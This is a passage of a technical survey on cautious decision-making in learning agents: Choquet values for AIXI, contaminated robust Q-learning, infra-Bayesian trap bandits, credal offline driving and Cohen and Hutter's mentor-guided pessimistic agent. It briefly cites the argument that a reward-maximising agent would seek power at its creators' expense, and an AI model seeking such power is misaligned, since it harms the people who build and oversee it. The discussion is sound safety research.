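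An older definition of AIXI's value, by contrast, counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI*. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction. The other gives a tiny reward ε once and nothing afterward, but the interaction never ends. The older definition values the first action at 0, so the agent chooses the second. The usual value, also called the recursive value, corrects this mistake.

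If the lowest possible reward is some number m instead of 0, the lemma gives

Choquet value = usual value + m × D,

where D is the expected total discount on the steps for which the agent has no prediction. The number m acts as a price on the unpredicted future, and the agent's caution depends on it.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the usual value with an environment they call perilous. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent knows all this, so it has nothing to learn.

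Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the first reward with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The usual value of this plan is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The agent therefore plays safe. If 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet value is also 2/3 and the Choquet agent plays safe too.

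Now suppose that the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The theorem no longer applies, and Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of the risky plan is then higher than its usual value. They don't calculate it, but it follows from their lemma. With probability 1/2 the predictions stop before the first reward. The worst continuation pays 1 at every step, which is worth 1. With probability 1/4 they stop after one reward, and the remaining steps are worth at least 1/2. With probability 1/8 they stop after two rewards, and the rest is worth at least 1/4. The missing probability therefore adds

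1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 + … = 2/3,

and the risky plan is worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. This is more than 1, so the Choquet agent takes the risk every time.

Whether choosing action 2 is reckless depends on what the missing probability represents. If it is the probability that the interaction ends, the agent gets 2/3 on average when it could have had 1. But if rewards of at least 1 keep coming and the agent just can't predict them, action 2 never yields less than action 1, and refusing it would be foolish. The Choquet agent cannot represent the possibility that the rewards stop, because every continuation it considers contains a reward at every step.

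If the lowest possible reward is m, the risky plan is worth 2/3 + 2m/3, so the agent takes the risk when m is above 1/2. This is true even if no environment ever pays m. If a designer adds −10 to the list of possible rewards and changes nothing else, the value of the risky plan falls to −6. With a very low m, an agent like AIXI would choose its actions almost entirely to keep its missing probability small.

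### Negative rewards

The usual value assigns a reward of 0 to every step after the history stops. Martin and colleagues make this explicit by proving that, for an agent that maximises this value, missing probability is equivalent to a chance of entering a permanent state with reward 0. The 0 comes from the way the sum is written, and nobody chose it as the value of death.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death if another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, death is the best available outcome, and Martin and colleagues prove that the agent then takes a fatal action whenever it has one. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's choices.

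They suggest that this could be useful for AI safety. An agent with negative rewards would have a motive to destroy itself once it became capable enough, which might stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. They also acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard.

The Choquet agent doesn't share this attraction to death. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 0, the discounts add up to 1, and an action removes all prediction from the start. Its usual value is 0, the highest possible. Its Choquet value is −1, the lowest possible, because the worst continuation pays −1 at every step. (The lemma extends to negative rewards because adding a constant to a utility function adds the same constant to its Choquet integral.)

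Subtracting 3 from every reward in the perilous environment shows how the two valuations differ. Each cell in the last two columns lists the value of always choosing action 1, then the value of always choosing action 2.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Lowest possible reward | Usual values | Choquet values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 and 2/3: safe | 1 and 2/3: safe |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 2/3: safe | 1 and 4/3: risky |
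| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 and −1/3: risky | −2 and −7/3: safe |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −2 and −1/3: risky | −2 and −5/3: risky |

The agent that uses the usual value is cautious when rewards are positive and takes risks when they are negative. The Choquet agent ignores the sign. It is cautious when a reward much worse than the safe one is possible, and takes the risk when the safe reward is the worst possible one. Its rule is easier to defend, since the zero of a reward scale is normally arbitrary. But neither agent is cautious in general, and the designer's list of rewards determines whether each one takes the risk.

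### What a surviving agent learns

An agent can't observe its own death, which distorts what it learns about danger. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with its *normalised* version, which rescales the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1. In the normalised perilous environment, action 2 always gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent chooses action 2 and receives a reward, the odds in favour of the perilous environment halve, because it assigned that reward probability 1/2 and the normalised environment assigned it probability 1. After ten such rewards, the odds have fallen by a factor of 1,024.

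The agent thus becomes more confident that it is safe as it survives more danger. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to 0 along the history it experiences, even if the true chance never falls. If the missing probability is interpreted as death, this is a selection effect, since only surviving agents can update. The result is unsurprising if the missing probability is instead interpreted as ignorance, because a program that makes complete predictions deserves more weight than one that assigns a total probability of only one half to the possible next observations at each step.

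Avoiding an action can protect the agent from harm, but it can also keep the agent from correcting a mistaken belief about that action. Suppose the agent gives the perilous environment a weight of 0.8 and the normalised one a weight of 0.2, and 0 is a possible reward. Always choosing action 2 is worth 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 2, or about 0.93, so the agent prefers action 1. Both environments make the same predictions about action 1, so the weights never change. The agent may be in the harmless environment, where it could have earned twice as much, but it will never find out. Martin and colleagues give a similar example in which AIXI believes that stepping off a cliff would be fatal, so it never takes the step and never tests the belief.

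### Keeping to the plan

Worst-case agents often want to abandon their plans when they get new information, but Wyeth and Hutter report that for this agent, a plan with the highest Choquet value at the start remains optimal later, except after histories that have probability 0.

This follows from the lemma, because the Choquet value is an ordinary expected value under P. Probability that went missing earlier is assigned the lowest utility among all continuations of the history at that point. Those continuations include every later action, even ones the agent would never take, so the agent's current choice can't change that utility, and the agent can ignore it when comparing choices. This leaves the part of the semimeasure that lies within the current history, divided by its total, which is the product rule for updating.

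In Petturiti and Vantaggi's three-state example, the product rule led to reversals. One focal set could lie partly inside the event the agent learned about, and its worst state could depend on the act. Here each focal set consists of all continuations of one history and has the same worst value under every plan. The agent is consistent because it describes what it doesn't know in this coarse way.

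### Which values a computer can approximate

AIXI is an ideal, but it matters whether real programs could approach it. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates that never fall and that converge to it. It is *limit computable* if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, even if they sometimes fall.

No version of AIXI is computable. If one were, an environment could simulate it, giving a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do and 1 forever after it did anything else. AIXI's mixture would include this environment. Leike and Hutter derive a contradiction from this, because AIXI would come to expect almost no reward even though a single departure from its plan would have a noticeable chance of earning 1 from then on.

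They also show that AIXI with the older value and an infinite horizon is not even limit computable, whereas an agent that comes within any chosen margin of the best recursive value is limit computable. Their proof requires non-negative rewards so that the total never decreases as the calculation includes more future steps.

Wyeth and Hutter extend this to other goals. The Choquet value of an agent's plan is lower semicomputable if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the semimeasure that results from the plan and the environment is lower semicomputable. Under the same conditions on the utility function, the highest value that any plan achieves is lower semicomputable if the environment is.

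This works because the integral is pessimistic. A program that has printed nothing for an hour may be stuck or about to print the next percept. Until it prints one, the estimate treats its probability as missing mass and values it at the worst continuation. When the percept appears, that mass moves to a smaller set of continuations whose worst member is at least as good, so further computation never lowers the estimate. If the agent valued death at 0 while living brought negative rewards, a new percept could lower the estimate, and Wyeth and Hutter confirm that the usual value is generally not lower semicomputable in that case.

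The gain is modest. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that it doesn't directly improve on the earlier result about near-optimal agents, which needs only limit computability, though it can help prove that a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length converges to the ideal. Sterkenburg raises a more basic difficulty with anything that can only be approximated. An agent that has to act must decide when to stop waiting for better estimates, and once it follows a computable rule for stopping, it is no longer a universal predictor.

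### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter are motivated partly by AI safety. They cite the argument that an agent built to maximise an external reward would seek power whatever rewards its creators chose, even at their expense. They therefore let the utility function rank whole histories directly, with or without rewards.

For some utility functions, the agent has no optimal policy. In one example, the agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is 1 − 1/t at step t, with no discounting. Claiming at step 10 gives 0.9 and claiming at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

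Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring *continuity*, which means that histories with a long enough common beginning must have nearly the same utility. The prize violates this because waiting forever is worth 0, while some history that is identical for the first thousand steps is worth more than 0.99. An optimal plan always exists when the utility function is continuous. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, because the rewards after a late enough step hardly affect the total.

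On the death interpretation, the designer must also assign a utility to the history ending at each point, and may choose any values that keep the utility function continuous. The Choquet integral covers only the case where an ending has the same utility as the worst continuation. A designer who considers death worse than every possible continuation, or better than the worst one, needs the more general theory and may lose the computability result.

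### Whether ignorance calls for pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter concede that reading the loss as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism". The belief function describes what the agent's programs fail to predict, and using the worst-case rule is a separate choice, as it was for the urn.

Suppose the agent uses the Hurwicz rule with a pessimism index α instead, and the possible rewards in the perilous environment are 0, 1 and 2. The risky plan has a lower expectation of 2/3 and an upper expectation of 2, so its value is 2 − 4α/3, and the agent chooses the safe plan only if α is above 3/4. The caution in the original example therefore requires fairly strong pessimism if the missing probability represents ignorance, but none if it represents death.

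The mixture gives no reason to expect the worst continuation. It contains simple programs that match the history so far and then give the lowest reward forever, but it also contains equally simple ones that give the highest. One could argue that the unpredicted part of an agent's future will probably turn out worse than the part it has planned, because an agent can't steer what it can't predict. That is a reason to expect a mediocre continuation, but not the worst one. Pessimism makes the value easier to approximate, but that isn't evidence about what will happen.

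Wyeth and Hutter mention the alternative of normalising the mixture in a principled way, but they see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability. The best-known method is due to Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI builds on. Roughly speaking, it ignores the programs that have stopped and rescales the predictions of the rest. In the perilous environment, it gives the risky plan a value of 2, the same as complete optimism does.

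## Caution in bandit and reinforcement-learning agents

A learning agent can be cautious in two ways. *Cautious choice* means picking the action with the best guarantee, given what the agent believes now. *Cautious exploration* means limiting the risks the agent takes to learn more. A lower expectation directly provides only cautious choice, so an agent that ends up choosing by the worst case may still have tried every dangerous action while learning.

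### Contaminated transitions

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to learn how to act. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ given s, a). A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know which state will come next.

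In a *robust* decision process, the agent allows for error in p. It assumes that an adversary picks the actual distribution of the next state from a credal set, and it maximises its worst-case expected total reward. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) uses the contaminated model as the credal set, so a share e of every transition may lead anywhere. The agent's knowledge of each next state is therefore exactly a belief function.

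They built this set into Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action and corrects it after every step. V(s), the value of a state, is the highest Q among its actions. Wang and Zou write their update for costs. For rewards, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

r(s, a) + γ(1 − e)V(s′) + γe × (the lowest V of any state),

where s′ is the state the agent has just reached. Setting e = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. The learner doesn't need to know p, because each observed transition serves as an estimate of it. Wang and Zou prove that Q converges to the correct worst-case values if the corrections shrink at a suitable rate, and that learning takes at most a constant factor longer than ordinary Q-learning. In their experiments, which trained both algorithms on an inaccurate model of the environment, the robust one earned much more.

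Only the learner's final choice is cautious here. It can follow any policy while it collects data, and the analysis of how fast it learns assumes that this policy keeps reaching every state and trying every action. That is harmless in a simulator, but a robot on a real road would have to try the dangerous actions too.

Wang and Zou also compare their set with a larger one, which contains every distribution that changes no event's probability by more than e. The larger set is more conservative, not less as they claim, because a minimum over a larger set can't be higher. It also may not correspond to a belief function. With four equally likely next states and e = 0.1, its lower probabilities would require a mass of −0.1 on each set of three states.

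Later work kept the contaminated model because it is easy to compute with. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapted it to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, and *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on Wang and Zou's update.

### Equal contamination shortens the horizon

This ease has a price. Under the best worst-case policy, the value of each state s satisfies

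V(s) = [the highest, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ(1 − e) × expected V(s′)] + γem,

where m is the lowest V of any state and the expectation uses p. The last term is the same for every state and every action. So V is also the value function of an ordinary decision process with transition probabilities p, discount factor γ(1 − e), and a fixed bonus of γem at every step. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out, adding a constant to all rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The cautious agent therefore acts exactly like an ordinary agent that discounts the future by γ(1 − e) instead of γ.

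*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves this result and treats it as a limit on the model's usefulness. Ordinary Q-learning with a lower discount factor would therefore have found the same policy as Wang and Zou's algorithm.

Contamination greatly shortens the planning horizon. An agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. Contamination of 0.01 lowers the discount factor to 0.9801 and the horizon to about 50 steps, and contamination of 0.05 lowers the horizon to about 17.

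A shorter horizon can make the agent less careful. Suppose an action gains 1 now and causes a loss of 2 fifty steps later. With γ = 0.99, an ordinary agent values the action at 1 − 2(0.99⁵⁰) = −0.21 and refuses it. With e = 0.01, the worst-case agent acts as if the value were 1 − 2(0.9801⁵⁰) = 0.27 and accepts it. The worst-case agent assumes that at every step the adversary may move it to the worst state regardless of what it does, so it has less reason to avoid later losses.

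The result changes if ignorance differs between actions. Let e(s, a) be the contamination for action a in state s. The worst-case value of the action is then

r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) − γ × e(s, a) × (expected V(s′) − m).

The last term is a penalty for ignorance. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that two actions both lead to states with an expected value of 10, and that the worst state is worth 0. A familiar action with contamination 0.01 loses 0.09, while an unfamiliar one with contamination 0.2 loses 1.8. The agent tries the unfamiliar action only if its immediate reward is at least 1.71 higher. This is what people usually mean by a cautious agent, and it comes from the difference between the two contamination levels. Raising both levels together makes the agent short-sighted, as before.

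Some researchers welcome the connection with discounting. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes a fail state with value 0, which makes m zero and removes the bonus. It concludes that a shorter horizon gives more robustness. That is correct for shocks that can strike at any time regardless of the action, but the delayed-loss example shows that it doesn't extend to harm caused by the agent's own actions.

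Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the equivalence in the other direction. They show that when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, lowering the discount factor amounts to planning for the worst case over contaminated models. In their performance guarantee, e is roughly proportional to 1/√N for N data points, so the agent is less cautious when it has more data. They recommend lowering the discount factor for large data sets with good coverage, when the algorithm has no other form of pessimism. This fits the derivation, since with good coverage an agent is about equally ignorant everywhere.

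*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises a different problem, that the contamination includes transitions that could never happen, such as a jump to the far side of a map. In its experiments, agents trained against such transitions had trouble learning a robust policy, and it proposes a narrower set that excludes them. Suppose the loose mass e can go only to states near the present one. The mass function still defines a belief function, but the worst state now depends on where the agent is and what it does. The penalty therefore no longer reduces to a discount, and the agent has a reason to avoid dangerous places such as the edge of a cliff.

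### An agent that does not learn

A bandit problem has no changing states, so the agent only picks one of several options, called *arms*, in each round. Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agents, which use the offset update, on bandit problems.

In the first test of caution, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. These probabilities can change every round, and an opponent may be setting them. When a reward has only two possible values, an interval of probabilities always defines a belief function. The first arm has mass 0.3 on {1}, 0.3 on {0} and 0.4 on {0, 1}, and the second has masses 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 on the same sets.

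The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent picks the second arm in every round and never learns anything. Even if the first arm gives higher rewards for a thousand rounds, the agent stays with the second, because an opponent could be making the first arm look attractive. This is correct under the stated assumptions, as Aryal and colleagues say, but it means the test covers only choice, not learning.

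Aryal and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, while a Bayesian agent who is sure that the first arm is better can have a regret of up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. But they acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also pick the second arm. An agent using the Hurwicz rule would pick it too, at any index, because the second arm also has the higher upper expectation. An agent using pignistic probabilities, which are 0.5 and 0.6, would make the same choice. The experiment shows the danger of a badly chosen prior, but it can't distinguish the worst-case rule from its main rivals.

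### Learning the credal sets

An agent that must learn which credal sets are correct has a harder problem, and Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study it. The learner has a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm, so even the true hypothesis describes the environment only partly. At the start an adversary picks the true hypothesis and keeps it secret. Each round then has three steps:

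1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

The value of an arm under a hypothesis is its lower expected reward. Let V* be the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis. The regret after T rounds is T × V* minus the learner's expected total reward. Regret therefore compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do.

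This standard is more lenient than the one Aryal and colleagues use. In the bandit with two intervals, V* is 0.4. An agent that always picks the second arm has no regret by Kosoy and Pathak's measure, even if the first arm would have given a reward with probability 0.7 in every round. By Aryal and colleagues' measure, its regret would then be 0.3 per round. A worst-case learner with low regret in Kosoy and Pathak's sense has met its guarantee, but if the environment was better than the worst case, it may have missed much of the available reward.

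The learner is pessimistic within each hypothesis and optimistic between hypotheses. Suppose the second arm is known to give a reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, while the first arm's interval is either 0.3 to 0.7 or 0.5 to 0.6. An agent that was also pessimistic between hypotheses would value the first arm at 0.3 and never try it. The optimistic learner takes the more favourable interval, values the first arm at that interval's lower end, 0.5, and tries it. If the arm keeps giving a reward at least half the time, the learner does better than the 0.4 guaranteed by the second arm. If the arm gives rewards less often over a long run, the learner can rule out the favourable interval and move to the second arm.

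Kosoy and Pathak do this for a bandit with infinitely many arms. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a list of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome, and its credal set for an arm contains every outcome distribution whose average satisfies the equations. A technical condition keeps the solution set from merely touching the boundary of the outcome ball. The hypotheses constrain expectations, as Lehrer's partially specified probabilities do, so their credal sets are more general than those of belief functions.

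The learner stores what it has seen as an *ellipsoid*, a stretched ball, in a space whose points combine an arm with an average outcome. The ellipsoid starts tiny. For each arm, the learner treats the average outcomes inside the ellipsoid as the ones the adversary can produce. If an arm has no such outcomes, the learner plays it to learn about it. Otherwise, it picks the arm whose worst reward inside the ellipsoid is highest. These worst-case rewards are optimistic because the ellipsoid covers roughly what the adversary has already done and tends to leave out some of what it could do.

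In the simpler of two versions, the learner plays the chosen arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them. A block that leads to an enlargement can add up to about n to the regret. Any other block adds about √n, because its outcomes were close to what the learner had allowed for. Over T rounds there are T/n blocks, so the total regret is about n log n + T/√n, and the best choice of n makes this grow like T^(2/3).

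The better version considers all outcomes but adds a penalty for those far from its observations, and it stops a block as soon as the average has deviated enough to be informative. Its regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. (OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the researchers' notes.) For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants. No learner can do better than √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with the same limit.

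Both versions run in polynomial time, but small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over finitely many possibilities. Another lets the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the arm with the best worst-case value is hard even if the agent already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding this arm is easy but learning is still hard. A standard algorithm for adversarial bandits avoids these difficulties when there are finitely many arms.

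An efficient learner of this kind still explores boldly, playing any arm that looks good under some hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. The regret bound treats a terrible outcome as a finite loss spread over T rounds, and no mistake is permanent because the same arms are available in every round. The √T bound doesn't protect a designer who is worried about a first mistake.

### The trap bandit

In the second bandit of Aryal and colleagues, one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also sometimes loses 1,000. The agent gives each arm an even chance of being the 0.7 arm but has no probability for a risky world, so it values each arm by the worse of the two cases.

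No belief function represents this knowledge exactly. There are four states, since the world can be safe or risky and either arm can be better. Apart from the labels, the credal set is the same as that of the investor with separate figures for Asia and Europe.

The Bayesian agents in the comparison had a definite prior probability for a risky world. Some greedily chose the action with the highest expected value. Others used *Thompson sampling*, an exploration method in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

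| True probability of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
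| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. Its caution did not prevent every catastrophe. The agent can't tell the arms apart at the start, so its first pull is random and may hit the trap.

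The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a trap that goes off on 1% of pulls. A pull of the trapped arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm, so a median regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds therefore corresponds to picking the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100, whereas an agent that chose at random would have a regret of only about 20. The infra-Bayesian agent learns from the rewards which arm gives a reward more often, then avoids that arm because it could be the trap.

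The agent can't easily learn that the world is safe, because it hardly ever pulls the better arm, and a pull without a catastrophe is almost equally probable in safe and risky worlds. Even a hundred such pulls would reduce the odds of a risky world by a factor of only 2.7.

Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on the probability q of a risky world. The higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10q, which is below the safe arm's 0.3 when q is above 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.05 would have started out as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent, and the one with a prior of 0.01 failed because its prior was below 4%. A designer who is confident that q is well below 4% gives up expected reward by planning for the worst case. One who can't tell whether q is 1% or 50% has a good argument for doing so, because wrongly choosing the higher-reward arm loses 9.6 per round, while wrongly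 avoiding it loses 0.4.

### Driving on recorded data

Agents can also avoid dangerous exploration by learning from data that someone else has collected. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a simulated car that has to reach a target on a grid. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. The car loses 1 point of reward for each step and 8 for a crash, which ends the drive, and gains 40 for reaching the target. The direct route has an expected reward of 20.4 and a crash rate of about 27%, while the detour always earns 14.

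The car plans its whole route from a fixed data set with 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell, none of them a crash, and k observations of each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. It uses these counts to calculate an interval for each cell's crash probability, keeping every probability under which the observed data are at least 15% as likely as under the best-fitting one. If a hazard cell has no recorded crash, the upper end of its interval is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. As with the two-armed bandit, each cell's interval is a belief function on a yes-or-no outcome.

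The decision rule uses *conditional value at risk*, here the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, instead of a plain lower expectation. It minimises an upper limit on the worst case of this risk over the intervals. Löhr and colleagues note that conditional value at risk is itself a worst-case expectation over the set of distributions that multiply no outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor. Such a set may not correspond to any belief function. For example, if three states are equally likely and the average is over the worst two thirds of outcomes, the set consists of the distributions that give no state more than 1/2, as in the urn where no colour makes up more than half of the balls.

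Three agents planned routes from 150 simulated data sets for each k and drove each route 1,000 times.

- The first used the single best estimate of each crash probability and maximised expected reward. It usually took the direct route, crashed in about 27% of drives, and earned 19.1 on average.
- The second also used the best estimates but minimised conditional value at risk. While the data contained no crash, its estimate for the hazard was 0, so it saw no risk to avoid and drove in. It switched to the detour once there were enough recorded crashes.
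- The third used the intervals and the same risk measure. It took the detour for every k and never crashed.

The second and third agents differ only in the intervals, so comparing them shows what the credal sets contribute. The sets matter when there are few observations and none is a crash. Once the crash probability is well known, the risk measure alone keeps the car off the direct route, but a plain lower expectation would not. With no crash on record, a plain lower expectation would favour the detour after eight observations of each hazard cell but the direct route after thirteen. With the true probabilities, it would take the direct route, which has an expected reward of 20.4 compared with 14 for the detour. Someone who finds a 27% crash rate unacceptable at those rewards either wants more than protection from ignorance or has set the penalty for a crash too low.

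The results were similar on a much larger map, which had over 8,000 free cells and a belt of hazards with a 1.2% crash risk per cell. The first agent crashed in about 13% of drives. The second still crossed the belt in most of its plans when it had 90 observations per hazard cell, and was safe only with at least 167. The third never crashed. Caution also sacrificed much less reward there, since the detour earned 164 against an expected 169.4 for the shortcut.

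The success of the third agent depends on how unevenly the data cover the map. Even after 1,000 observations, each ordinary cell has an upper crash probability of 0.0019, which gives the 25-cell detour a worst-case crash probability of 0.046. If the data held just 20 crash-free observations of every cell, the worst-case crash probability would be about 0.91 for the detour and 0.49 for the direct route. The car would then prefer the direct route because it is shorter, for the same reason that equal contamination makes an agent short-sighted. Collecting the data also involves crashes, an average of 30 for 50 observations of each of the six hazard cells.

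### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An earlier proposal, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), deals with exploration directly. It describes an ideal agent that can hand its decisions to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. Like AIXI, the agent starts with a prior over world models and updates it by Bayes' rule.

To choose an action, the agent lists the models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their total probability exceeds a level β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models. Suppose four models have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03. With β = 0.8 the agent considers the first two, and with β = 0.95 it considers the first three. It ignores the fourth unless β is at least 0.97, even if that model predicts terrible outcomes. The agent takes the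 worst case over a set of models without using a mass function. The set changes with every observation, so the agent can learn even though it is pessimistic.

Pessimism makes the agent less likely to try anything new, so the mentor does the exploring. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is 0.

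Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually comes at least close to the mentor's and may exceed it, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result covers any class of events up to a given complexity. A designer can choose the set of models and β so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes an event in the class that hasn't happened before. The designer doesn't have to know which events to worry about. The result is plausible because past experience can't refute a model in which a new event brings the lowest possible reward forever. If β is high enough to keep that model in the set, causing the event looks too dangerous to the agent.

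The guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the agent's models and the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. It applies to both improvements and disasters, so an agent that avoids every unprecedented event will avoid a new cure as well as a new kind of accident. The general form of the agent can't run on a real computer, though Cohen and Hutter hope practical approximations would keep the main properties.

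The agents of 2026 can run on real computers because they solve narrower problems, but none has a mentor. Kosoy and Pathak's learner explores optimistically, the infra-Bayesian agent has to risk its first pull, and the car relies on crashes that others have recorded. In the trap bandit, a mentor who knew the safe arm could have spared the agent that risk by showing it which arm to pull. A mentor who didn't know could set off the trap. Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the agent's own actions. Once the mentor has caused an event, the event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause it again.
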